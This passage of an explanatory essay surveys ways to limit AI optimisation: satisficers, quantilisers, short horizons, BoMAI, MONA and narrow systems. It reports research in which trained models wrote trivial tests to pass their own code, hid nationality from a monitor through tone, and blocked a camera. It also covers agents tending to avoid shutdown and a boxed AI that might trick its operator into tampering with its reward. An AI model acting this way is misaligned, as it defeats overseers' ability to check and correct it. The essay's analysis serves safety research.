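How much this matters depends on what the subprocess can do. A memory manager that only moves data around is as harmless as a chess engine, however hard it optimises. A predictor that can order experiments to improve its own accuracy might spend the whole million-dollar budget after the system already has an acceptable molecule. Designers would have to check both what each part optimises for and what it can affect, and in a large trained network it isn't obvious where one part ends and another begins.

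### Satisficers

A satisficer needs no price on effort. Arbital gives the broom the rule of accepting any policy $\pi$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \ge 0.95.$$

Filling the cauldron once, with a 99.9% chance of success, is acceptable. A second check would raise the expected utility but couldn't make the policy any more acceptable, so the system has no reason to keep making improvements. We need experiments to find out whether a language model told to reach a target level really stops there.

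The rule determines which plans are acceptable but not which one to choose. Flooding the workshop also fills the cauldron with a probability above 0.95, and so does a plan that fills it and then destroys the world after one o'clock. If the system takes the first acceptable plan it finds, its safety depends on the order in which it searches. If it takes the quickest, it is maximising speed.

This problem is worse for difficult tasks. For the cauldron, almost any sensible plan meets the threshold. But suppose ordinary plans for the ministry's drug have a 30% chance of success, and only plans that take over every laboratory in the country reach 95%. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 can then choose only extreme plans. With a threshold of 0.25, it can accept an ordinary plan, which will fail 70% of the time. The designers give up capability by accepting this lower chance of success, and they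 can choose a sensible threshold only if they already have some idea of what ordinary effort would achieve.

Stuart Armstrong argued that the rule may also fail to keep a satisficer a satisficer. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, he begins from the fact that a maximiser of $U$ does at least as well by $U$, in expectation, as a satisficer would in its place:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximiser of } U \text{ exists}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}].$$

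Setting aside cases in which others punish an agent for being a maximiser, Armstrong argues that a satisficer with a strategy that would reach its threshold could also reach it by rewriting itself as a maximiser and leaving the strategy to its new self. For a system that can modify itself, this may be easier than carrying out a complicated strategy. He concludes that without very well-made rules against such rewriting, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

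A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximiser. Sally wants an expected value of at least nine paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she declines. A satisficing Sally would accept the nine, since nine is enough, so before the toss her expected value is only (0.5 × 8) + (0.5 × 9) = 8.5. A maximising Sally would decline, so her expected value is (0.5 × 8) + (0.5 × 10) = 9. Sally therefore turns herself into a maximiser before the toss to reach her threshold.

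If Sally could choose a strategy for the whole show in advance, she would plan to decline the nine and would not need to rewrite anything. Armstrong accepted this, but observed that a satisficer that plans this way already behaves like a maximiser in many situations.

Outside such cases, the argument shows only that the rule permits a satisficer to become a maximiser, not that it requires this. If remaining a satisficer already meets the threshold, both options are acceptable. Armstrong made this point himself in *Agents that don’t become maximisers*. A satisficer that accepts policy $q$ must also accept any policy $p$ that a maximiser would prefer to $q$, but it doesn't have to switch. The word "want" in his earlier title is therefore too strong for the general case.

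Allowing a satisficer to choose a maximiser is still a problem if that is the first acceptable plan its search finds. The satisficer doesn't even have to change itself. Another commenter pointed out that building a maximising helper to gather resources is often a simple and effective way to reach a threshold, and that the helper may keep working, unsupervised, after the satisficer has stopped. This would be a needlessly roundabout way to fill a cauldron, but building a stronger problem-solver might be the easiest part of a plan to solve a research problem that nobody knows how to solve.

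Armstrong also described agents that have a reason not to become maximisers, because they aim to keep expected utility within a range. Suppose three actions yield utilities of 0, 5 and 10, one is removed at random, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. A maximiser takes the better of the two remaining actions and averages (5 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 8.3, which is too high. The agent can instead choose 5 over 0, 10 over 5 and 0 over 10, which averages 5. These choices are circular, so no agent maximising a utility function over the three actions would make them.

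Such an agent could still pursue an extreme plan and deliberately spoil it. If the range is 0.8 to 1, it could choose a plan that is certain to succeed, follow it with 90% probability, and otherwise do nothing. In the comments, someone who appears to be Armstrong concedes that the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer. The agent may also have a reason to avoid information. If its expected score is already in the range, reading a test result could move the score out of it. An agent doing drug research would be of little use if it had a motive to ignore test results.

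Designers could also rule out the flooded workshop with an impact penalty, which subtracts points in proportion to how much the system changes the world compared with doing nothing. Soares lists impact measures as an open research problem, alongside "mild optimization", the problem of making a system not try too hard. But the ministry wants a large change. A drug that works alters thousands of lives, and if every difference were penalised, the system would lose points for each patient who survived. Designers would therefore have to exempt the intended effects, including the remote ones, and so would again have to specify much of what people care about. The impact penalty is also hard to weight, for the same reason as the penalty on effort, because a heavy one makes doing nothing the best plan and a light one may prevent very little.

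### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule she calls quantilisation, which depends on how unusual a plan is as well as how good it is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. The system starts from a trusted distribution of actions, $\gamma$, such as the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$. With $q = 0.1$, it behaves like a person on one of the best tenth of their attempts.

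The rule comes with a guarantee about harm. Restricting the choice to a fraction $q$ of the distribution can multiply the probability of any single action by at most $1/q$. If $Q$ is the quantiliser's distribution and $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ does, then

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q} \quad\text{and so}\quad \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ has at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and one with $q = 0.01$ has at most a hundred times. These limits hold even if nobody has specified what the harms are. Suppose the trusted distribution is the behaviour of a human stock trader who has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing the market on a given task. The second quantiliser has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance, while a maximiser is certain to crash the market if that is the most profitable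 action. Taylor also proved that quantilising is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

The guarantee partly answers Armstrong, because handing the job to a maximiser is a good way to reach a threshold but not necessarily a good way to quantilise. If only one human plan in a hundred million involves building a maximiser, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ does so at most once in a million tasks. This protection is probably weaker now than it was in 2015, because programmers now routinely start optimisers and AI agents, and such a step would not be rare in a distribution that imitates them.

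Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual steps, each with a probability of 0.01 under the trusted distribution, so a person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. A system that quantilises each step separately with $q = 0.1$ can raise the probability of each step to 0.1 and that of the disaster to one in a thousand, an increase by a factor of 1,000 instead of ten. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games for this sort of reason, and also where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A system could avoid this multiplication by quantilising over whole plans, but a plan for a month of research has to specify in advance what to do about every possible result.

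The more serious cost appears when a problem is hard. The rule treats rare solutions exactly as it treats rare disasters. Suppose that the actions which solve a problem have a total probability of $10^{-9}$ under the trusted distribution, and that the system ranks them at the top. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ finds one with a probability of only

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-2}} = 10^{-7}.$$

For a chance of one half, the designers would need $q = 2 \times 10^{-9}$. If the expected harm of the trusted distribution is $10^{-6}$, on a scale where 1 is a catastrophe, the bound becomes

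$$\frac{10^{-6}}{2 \times 10^{-9}} = 500.$$

Expected harm on this scale can't exceed 1 anyway, so a bound of 500 guarantees nothing.

In general, let $p$ be the probability of a solution under the trusted distribution, $h$ its expected harm and $s$ the chance of success that the designers want. They need $q = p/s$, which gives a bound of

$$\frac{h}{q} = \frac{s\,h}{p}.$$

The ratio of harm to solutions in the trusted distribution is therefore what matters. For a one-half chance of success with expected harm below 0.01, the harm in that distribution must be no more than a fiftieth of the probability of a solution. In the example, that limit is $2 \times 10^{-11}$, and no one could confirm that ordinary human behaviour is that safe.

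### A better distribution to choose from

The formula also shows that quantilisers could become useful for hard problems if they started from a distribution in which solutions are less rare. A trained model might provide one. Suppose a model with scientific training solves the problem once in a thousand attempts and its expected harm is still $10^{-6}$. The designers can then get a one-half chance of success while keeping expected harm to at most 0.0005.

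A system can also easily approximate quantilising such a model by drawing $N$ answers from it, scoring them and keeping the best, a method called best-of-$N$ sampling. The system can only choose an answer it has drawn, so each answer's probability rises by a factor of at most $N$, and so does the expected harm. If one in a thousand of the model's answers is a solution, about 700 draws give an even chance of finding at least one. If only one in a billion is, the system needs about 700 million draws, so the weak distribution requires far more computation and loosens the limit on expected harm.

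It is doubtful that the harm would stay at $10^{-6}$. Training that makes working plans a million times more common may make harmful working plans more common too. If half of the model's solutions were catastrophic, $h$ would be at least 0.0005, and the bound for a one-half chance of success would rise to 0.25. The actual harm would match that bound, because the system would find a solution half of the time and half of those solutions would be catastrophic. This is another form of Wentworth's worry about plans for curing cancer. A quantiliser has no defence against it, because it only limits how far the system departs from the trusted distribution, so its safety depends on whether that distribution deserves the trust.

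A model trained only to predict human writing is the most likely to resemble human behaviour. Developers get much better problem-solvers by training such models further, with rewards for correct solutions. Much of the search then happens during training, before the quantiliser chooses anything, and a quantiliser that stays close to a heavily optimised model may still behave very differently from people. Designers therefore still need to limit optimisation, but must do so during training.

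### How far to push an imperfect score

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue for a limit of this kind. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In their notation, $G$ is what a developer really wants from a model, $M$ is the score that training uses in its place, and the discrepancy between them is

$$\xi = M - G.$$

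Training favours models with a high $M$. A model can have a high $M$ because it is good or because $M$ greatly overstates how good it is. As optimisation gets stronger, it keeps helping if very good models are more common than very large errors. If very large errors are more common, it first becomes useless and then reduces $G$, in some cases without any lower bound. For this analysis, Maier and colleagues draw on mathematical work by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and others.

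For example, suppose that one plan in a million is harmful but gets the highest score because of a flaw in the scoring, and that the other plans are scored accurately. Among the top-scoring thousandth of plans, only one in a thousand is harmful and the rest are excellent, so someone who inspected them would see almost nothing wrong. But all the plans in the top-scoring millionth are harmful.

Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't find this breaking point in advance, because they would need to know how the errors are distributed, which requires an exact statement of $G$. They therefore call for a principled limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI systems, either by stopping training early or by giving the model less capacity.

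They make a stronger case for caution than for expecting the worst. The theorems cover particular families of probability distributions, and the claim that harmful over-optimisation is a "plausible default" rests on the observation that a score for general-purpose systems leaves many things unmeasured, and errors could grow in any of them. The proposal is also hard to apply in practice. If nobody can locate the breaking point, it is unclear how early to stop, and stopping earlier always gives up some capability.

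Experiments on language models look more hopeful because they use tasks for which a better measure of quality is available. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-$N$ sampling with an imperfect scoring model. The paper compares this to an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. As $N$ grows, the highest-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be one the scoring model overrates.

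Suppose that an answer's true quality equals its rank under the scorer, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of answers have merely fooled the scorer and are worth 0. The expected quality of the winner is then

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,(0.95)^{N+1}.$$

True quality is 0.45 with one draw, peaks at 0.62 with four, and falls to 0.52 with ten and 0.07 with fifty, even though the winner's score keeps rising. Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-$N$ and a class of similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once. It can rise and then fall, as here, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

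A single turning point is fairly easy to find. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, works out how hard to optimise from answers that have both an imperfect score and a true score. In their experiments, stopping at that point reduced the damage from over-optimisation and took little computation. Maier and colleagues claim only that developers can't find the breaking point when they can't measure what they want, so this result doesn't refute them, but it shows that their claim matters less for some tasks than for others. A ministry could calibrate a system on old drugs with known results, but the calibration would carry over to new molecules only if the scorer made the same kinds of error about them.

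*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries changing the score instead of the number of draws. It subtracts a penalty that grows as answers become less typical of the model, on the grounds that the scorer is reliable only for typical answers. The experiments trained the penalty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then tested it on GSM8K, on the harder problems of MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of quite different reasoning tasks. These tests can show whether a penalty learned in one domain also works in another.

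They are less informative about problems whose solutions are unusual. In school mathematics, a model's typical answers are often correct, so a penalty on strangeness mostly removes mistakes. If the only molecule that works against the ministry's disease is unlike anything in the model's usual output, the same penalty counts against it, and the system may propose a familiar molecule that doesn't work.

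## Limiting how far ahead the objective reaches

Designers who can't say how good is good enough can still limit how far into the future results count. The system may then still maximise output, but only output that comes soon. Gathering resources usually reduces output at first and increases it later, so with a short enough horizon the benefit comes too late to count.

### When gathering resources pays

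Suppose a system produces one unit of output per step. It can instead spend $k$ steps gathering resources, with no output, and then produce two units per step. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, it gets $H$ units if it starts work at once and $2(H-k)$ if it gathers first. Gathering pays only if

$$2(H-k) > H, \quad\text{that is,}\quad H > 2k.$$

If the ministry's system needs 10 days to set up a second laboratory, and its objective counts only the next 15 days, it has no reason to set one up.

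Designers often use a discount factor $g$, between 0 and 1, instead of a cut-off. Output $t$ steps from now then counts $g^t$ times as much as output now. Starting work at once is worth $1 + g + g^2 + \dots = 1/(1-g)$, and gathering first is worth $2g^k/(1-g)$. Gathering pays only if

$$g^k > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For $k = 10$, this means a discount factor above about 0.933.

A cut-off protects against resource gathering more reliably than a discount factor does when the gain is very large. Suppose ten steps of gathering multiply output by a million instead of two. A system with a ten-step horizon still gains nothing by gathering, because it has no time left to use the resources. But with any discount factor above about 0.25, the system now does better by gathering.

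A short horizon removes the incentive to gather resources only when gathering them is slow relative to the horizon. Getting a second laboratory takes days, but a system might be able to rent more computers in an hour, in which case any horizon longer than two hours gives it a reason to do so.

The main difficulty is that many useful tasks are long. If the drug needs 100 units of work, the system takes 100 days without the second laboratory and 10 + 50 = 60 days with it. In general, gathering first finishes a job of $N$ units sooner whenever $N > 2k$. An objective that reaches to the end of such a job restores the reason to gather. An objective that reaches only 15 days ahead doesn't, but it also leaves out the finished drug. If the ministry rewards nothing else, the system has no basis for preferring one action to another in the first weeks.

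### The power-seeking theorem

The example assumes an objective that more resources help to achieve. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how common such objectives are. It studies agents that act perfectly in an environment with a finite number of states, each carrying some reward.

In their main example, the agent starts at a junction. It can enter a shutdown state that it can never leave, a room on the left or a room on the right. In the right-hand room it can stay for ever in either of two places, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one. They define the power of a state $s$ as the average, over many possible reward functions $R$, of how well the agent can do from there:

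$$\text{Power}(s, g) = \frac{1-g}{g}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s, g) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,g)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the starting state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $g$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. Each of the two places in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

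In the proof, whenever an assignment of rewards makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards in the left-hand room with those in the matching places on the right makes going right better. Every assignment that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so among all the rearrangements of a given set of rewards, at least as many favour right as favour left.

This result holds for every discount factor, but only where one branch contains an exact copy of the options in the other. Turner and colleagues proved a further theorem that applies to many more environments, but only at a discount factor of 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown, because it is only one of many places where they could end up. At the junction, the agent has four places where it can stay for ever, including shutdown, and shuffling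 the rewards gives shutdown the highest of the four a quarter of the time. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that avoiding shutdown is best for at least three-quarters of the rearrangements.

At a discount factor of 0, the agent optimises only the reward of the next state. If all rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, left and right are then equally likely to be best, and the tendency disappears. For discount factors between 0 and 1, the theorem doesn't give the size of the majority. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with discount factors near 1 will accumulate resources at the expense of others.

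The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we can learn little about any actual agent by counting rearranged reward functions. As an example, he says that he values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. One could list many other crimes against her, and most rearrangements of his values would favour one of them, but that doesn't mean he is law-abiding by luck. Neither his upbringing nor an AI system's training selects values at random. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, since they note that designers try to specify good rewards.

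Thorstad also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could apparently make agents safe by giving them access to it. If one replies that a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, then one must accept that the number of states is not a good guide to what agents do, which also undermines the argument about shutdown.

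Thorstad adds that power in this sense is only a good position for reaching one's goals, such as saving the whales. That is very different from taking control away from people. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad draws on, notes that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, because it leaves fewer other agents to interact with.

These are good reasons not to use the theorem as a forecast, but they don't affect the arithmetic of the second laboratory. A designer who gives a system an objective that rises with output has chosen one that resources help to achieve, regardless of how common such objectives are. The arithmetic can't show how far the system will go to get those resources. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other things.

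### Boxed Myopic AI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a system called Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator inside. At each step, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses its text to maximise only the total reward for the current episode, and opening the door to the room ends the episode.

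To leave, the operator presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. Every remaining step gets a reward of 0. The next episode starts when an operator returns and the door locks again. Each episode also has a time limit.

BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then its rewards for the episode are final. It might be able to persuade the operator to leave and buy a thousand computers, but they would arrive too late to increase those rewards. Designers of an ordinary short-horizon system have to guess how quickly it could get useful resources, whereas BoMAI's room ensures that getting outside resources always takes longer than the episode.

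BoMAI learns how its world works by updating the probabilities of a huge set of possible world-models as evidence comes in, and it plans with the most probable one. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from this. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of calling on the mentor falls towards zero, and that in the limit BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

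However, BoMAI might learn a wrong model of its reward, in which the reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed. As long as nobody has ever altered the memory, both models fit the evidence equally well. But under the wrong model, BoMAI has an incentive to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the stored number. A short horizon in the objective is therefore not enough, because the system's model must also imply that nothing can change its rewards after the episode ends.

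To rule out the dangerous belief, Cohen and colleagues penalise world-models for the memory they use to simulate events during an episode. A model that uses $\ell$ cells of memory starts with a probability proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, each extra cell makes the model ten times less probable initially. A model in which outside events change the current episode's rewards has to simulate those events as well as the room, so it should need more memory. Models can do any other simulation of the outside world between episodes, when memory use is not penalised. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1.

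The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities that BoMAI considers. To make sure of this, the set has to be enormous (all computable functions, for example), so no real computer could run the algorithm.
- Every sufficiently accurate model with the dangerous belief needs more memory than the true model. As a first piece of evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that the better programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This is a long way from the claim itself.
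- Nobody tampers with the computer, and no information leaves the sealed room.

The result also holds only in the limit, so it does not give a number of episodes after which BoMAI is safe. A stronger memory penalty probably makes the wait longer, because the true model also uses memory and the penalty lowers its starting probability.

Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than its mentor, since it would learn everything it can from its observations. Given enough data about cancer, it could propose groundbreaking research. But its reward depends on what the operator finds convincing before she leaves the room. The ministry's operator can't run a week of laboratory tests in the room, so she has to rate a molecule on the case BoMAI makes for it. She can type in the test results at the start of the next episode, and BoMAI will learn from them, but it will still be rewarded for convincing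 her. Cohen and colleagues suggest that operators who have been fooled once should ask, in a later episode, for the best argument against the next proposal.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use an overseer's judgement to solve the problem of long tasks. Their method applies to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by strengthening whatever behaviour earns reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the system choose its action at step $i$ to maximise the sum of all rewards from then on:

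$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

Under MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), training counts only

$$r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In the example of the second laboratory, a day of production earns an immediate reward of 1 and a day of gathering earns 0. Under MONA, the system learns to gather only if the overseer rates gathering more than one point above producing. It can still make a sensible investment, but it doesn't learn a scheme whose benefits the overseer can't see.

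MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which a system uses several steps to get a high reward in a way its designers don't want. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both the same rewards.

In one experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. Another model rates the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which its code could easily pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve,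 and they think this affected what it learned.

In the loan environment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer, and the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that hid nationality in the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and the monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, that model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score didn't change, and it was about as high as a model can get without using nationality.

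The third environment is a simple grid with two boxes, where the agent's task is to push one into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box, then push both into the hole and collect two rewards. The agent did the task as intended with a one-step horizon, but learned to block the camera when the horizon was long enough.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always find such tricks. In an auction environment that Farquhar and colleagues describe in an appendix, two bidders could have gained by taking turns to win at very low prices. The bidders tried various ways of coordinating but never settled on one.

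### What short-sighted training costs

MONA lost reward in both language-model environments, but the lost reward came from behaviour that nobody wanted. On the measures the designers cared about, it either did as well as possible or did better than the method it was compared with. These experiments therefore found little real loss of capability, but they used two-step tasks in which the necessary foresight was easy to provide.

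The grid gives a better idea of how a short horizon can hurt performance, because the researchers could make the overseer's judgement worse. As they added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent did the job less reliably. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but some horizons that were long enough for the job were still too short for the camera trick.

In theory, training a system one step at a time loses no performance if the overseer is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the system is optimal if approval equals the value of continuing with the best possible policy. If approval instead reflects how well a human expert would continue from that point, the system does at least as well as the expert, and can do better because it picks the action the expert rates highest at every step. But it won't learn a strategy whose early steps look bad to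 everyone. Their example is AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a brilliant move that looked like a blunder to top players and that MONA would probably never have found.

Letting the overseer see how things turn out can make up for her limited foresight, but it can also bring back reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loans by basing approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. Reward hacking returned because the model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary. Approval therefore protects against such schemes only while it depends on whether a plan looks good beforehand, which also limits it to what the overseer can foresee.

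MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that stores the expected answer to each test. Designers can make the steps smaller, but the overseer must then make more judgements. And even if training counts only the next step, the resulting system's aims could extend beyond it. Language models learn to predict one word-fragment at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. A system might also bring longer-range aims from another part of its training, and MONA only avoids rewarding them.

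### How much long-range planning is worth

How much a short horizon limits a system depends on how much the system would gain by planning further ahead than people can follow. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman think it would gain little. They count winning a chess game or designing a bridge as short-term goals, because others can judge the product on its own merits. A long-term goal is something like a company's strategy for the next decade, which nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out.

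Their main reason is that the world is hard to predict. A better weather model greatly improves the forecast for tomorrow but hardly improves the forecast for three months ahead, when even the best model does no better than the seasonal average. They expect the same of business and politics. As further evidence, they cite test scores from the Swedish army. Chief executives of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower, at about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man compared with about 1.2 for doctors. This is weak evidence about AI, since it compares people within the ordinary human range, and companies choose their leaders for other qualities too.

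Barak and Edelman conclude that the contest to worry about is between AI systems with long-term goals and people assisted by AI systems with short-term goals. They think an AI engineer would be extremely useful, but an AI chief executive would have little advantage over a human one with AI advisers. MIRI takes nearly the opposite view, since it expects long jobs to need AI systems that pursue a goal persistently.

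Unpredictability is a better argument against elaborate plans than against gathering resources. Nobody needs a forecast for next year to know that a second laboratory will be useful. If the whole drug project has a 5% risk of ending each day, that risk acts as a discount factor of 0.95. Since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$ is above one half, setting up the laboratory is still worthwhile. MIRI's argument also relies on persistence, which doesn't require a system to foresee every obstacle. A commenter on the essay similarly argued that an AI system would need only one long-range strategy that works, while Barak and Edelman have to show that none would.

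Barak and Edelman's argument about training is stronger. If a system gets its reward only at the end of a long task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, it reaches the reward in 37% of attempts at 100 steps but in only 0.004% at 1,000 steps. This gives developers a practical reason to reward shorter pieces of work. Barak and Edelman also predicted that a programming system trained on each task separately would not write a faulty test now to make its later tasks easier. In the experiment with tests and code, the model trained one step at a time didn't learn to do this, which supports their prediction. But the model trained across both steps did learn it, and Farquhar and colleagues observe that developers increasingly train language models over many steps.

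How well an overseer can do the long-term planning probably depends on how well people understand the route to the goal. Drug developers have decades of records of which early results tend to lead to a working medicine, so the ministry's overseer could approve sensible first steps. Newer fields have no such records. Another commenter objected that science also needs long-term plans, citing the mathematician Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture (a problem about three-dimensional shapes). It was far from obvious that his outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. An overseer with Hamilton's confidence in the idea could have rewarded a short-sighted system for working on it, but most others would have had no reason to.

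## Limiting a system to one domain or to selected knowledge

Designers who can't keep a system's planning horizon short might instead limit it to one domain. An ordinary chess engine, for example, is harmless however far ahead it plans. If the ministry's system had information only about chemistry and biology, it couldn't plan to steal computing time, because it would have no information about other computers.

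### Where narrow systems have succeeded

The clearest successes are in chess and in predicting protein structures. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started in 2017 with only the rules of chess, played tens of millions of games against itself and overtook the best existing engine within a day. The company's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 contest to predict structures that laboratories had not yet published, many of its predictions were about as accurate as the laboratory measurements.

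These problems have features that the drug request mostly lacks:

| Problem | Possible solutions | Test of success | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Legal moves | Win, draw or loss | Unlimited games of self-play |
| Protein structure | Positions for the atoms of one molecule | Comparison with a measured structure | Well over 100,000 published structures |
| Formal proof | Sequences of permitted steps | A checker accepts or rejects the proof | Existing proofs and the system's own successes |
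| A new drug | Molecules, doses, trial designs | Years of trials in patients | Records of past drugs, mostly failures |

AlphaFold couldn't produce new measurements by playing against itself, but it didn't need to, because it could learn from protein structures that biologists had spent decades collecting. No comparable collection of answers exists for diseases that nobody has cured.

Parts of the drug request still suit a narrow system. If the ministry names a protein and asks for molecules that bind to it, programmers can describe the candidates and a laboratory can test them fairly quickly. But someone must first decide that this protein is the right target, which may be much of the difficulty. So the capability lost by using a narrow system depends partly on how much of the problem people can solve beforehand.

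### General abilities behind narrow ones

For the rest of the job, the ministry might want a more general system with some abilities reduced. In *Limited AGI*, an encyclopaedia entry last updated in 2017, Yudkowsky sees the appeal of this approach, because leaving out a dangerous search is safer than running it and trying to ensure it returns a harmless answer.

But he objects that abilities in particular domains often derive from a more general architecture. An artificial general intelligence doesn't have separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its designers can't set the two abilities at different levels. His example of a system that drives red cars but not blue ones has the same difficulty. In the ministry's case, the skill a system uses to get round a failed experiment may also let it get round a spending limit.

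Yudkowsky also criticises proposals to make an AI system unambitious by removing its "drive" or "emotion". These proposals depend on ambition being a separate part of the system, but an agent that maximises expected utility has no such part. Designers would need to understand the system's internal processes well, including where they naturally divide, to know which limits are easy to impose. He considers limiting the system's ability to model other minds in detail. This would be valuable in the ministry's system, because manipulating an operator requires some understanding of her. But a language model learns about minds from almost everything people write.

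The objection doesn't apply to AlphaFold, because nobody made it by restricting a general intelligence. It also applies more to abilities than to facts, since even a system that reasons very well can't work out a stranger's telephone number from the laws of arithmetic.

### Drexler's compressed learner

Drexler built his 2015 proposal on this difference between the ability to learn and the knowledge already learned. He begins with an AI system that can write other AI systems, and gives it the task of producing the smallest possible system that can still learn. In symbols, if $\ell(A)$ is the length of the shortest available description of a system $A$, the task is

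$$\min_A \ell(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{score}(A\ \text{after teaching}) \ge \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the pass mark on a broad set of tests. The small system takes the tests only after suitable lessons, so it has no need to store the lessons beforehand.

Compression should remove anything bulky that a teacher can easily supply. Drexler's main example is vocabulary. Infants can learn any language without being born knowing its words, and someone who has never encountered Chinese can't work out its vocabulary by reasoning. The same holds for history, most of biology, and the parts of chemistry that depend on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. Mathematics and logic would probably remain. Compression should also remove any specific plan for acting in the world, because such a plan contains many facts that a learner doesn't need.

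Developers would then teach copies of this nearly empty learner different specialities, recording everything they taught each one. One copy might learn the mechanics, heat flow and aerodynamics needed to design a hypersonic aircraft, without learning any politics or human language. They could compress each specialist again, this time removing its ability to learn. Each would receive tasks and return answers only in a fixed technical format, such as equations or engineering specifications. After each task, the developers would restore the specialist to its original state, so that it couldn't infer what the outside world is like from a long series of tasks. If they wanted it to benefit from experience, they could store good designs in a separate catalogue.

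The starting point matters a great deal for the dispute over bounded tasks. Drexler assumes that AI has already reached the threshold of rapid, open-ended improvement and that nobody understands how the resulting systems work. He also assumes that this ability arrives before AI agents become dangerous, or that developers can go back to a harmless earlier version and produce it again under control. His specialists are bounded, but an open-ended system makes them. (The compression task is open-ended as well, since a shorter description is always better, although Drexler limits the resources the compressor can use.)

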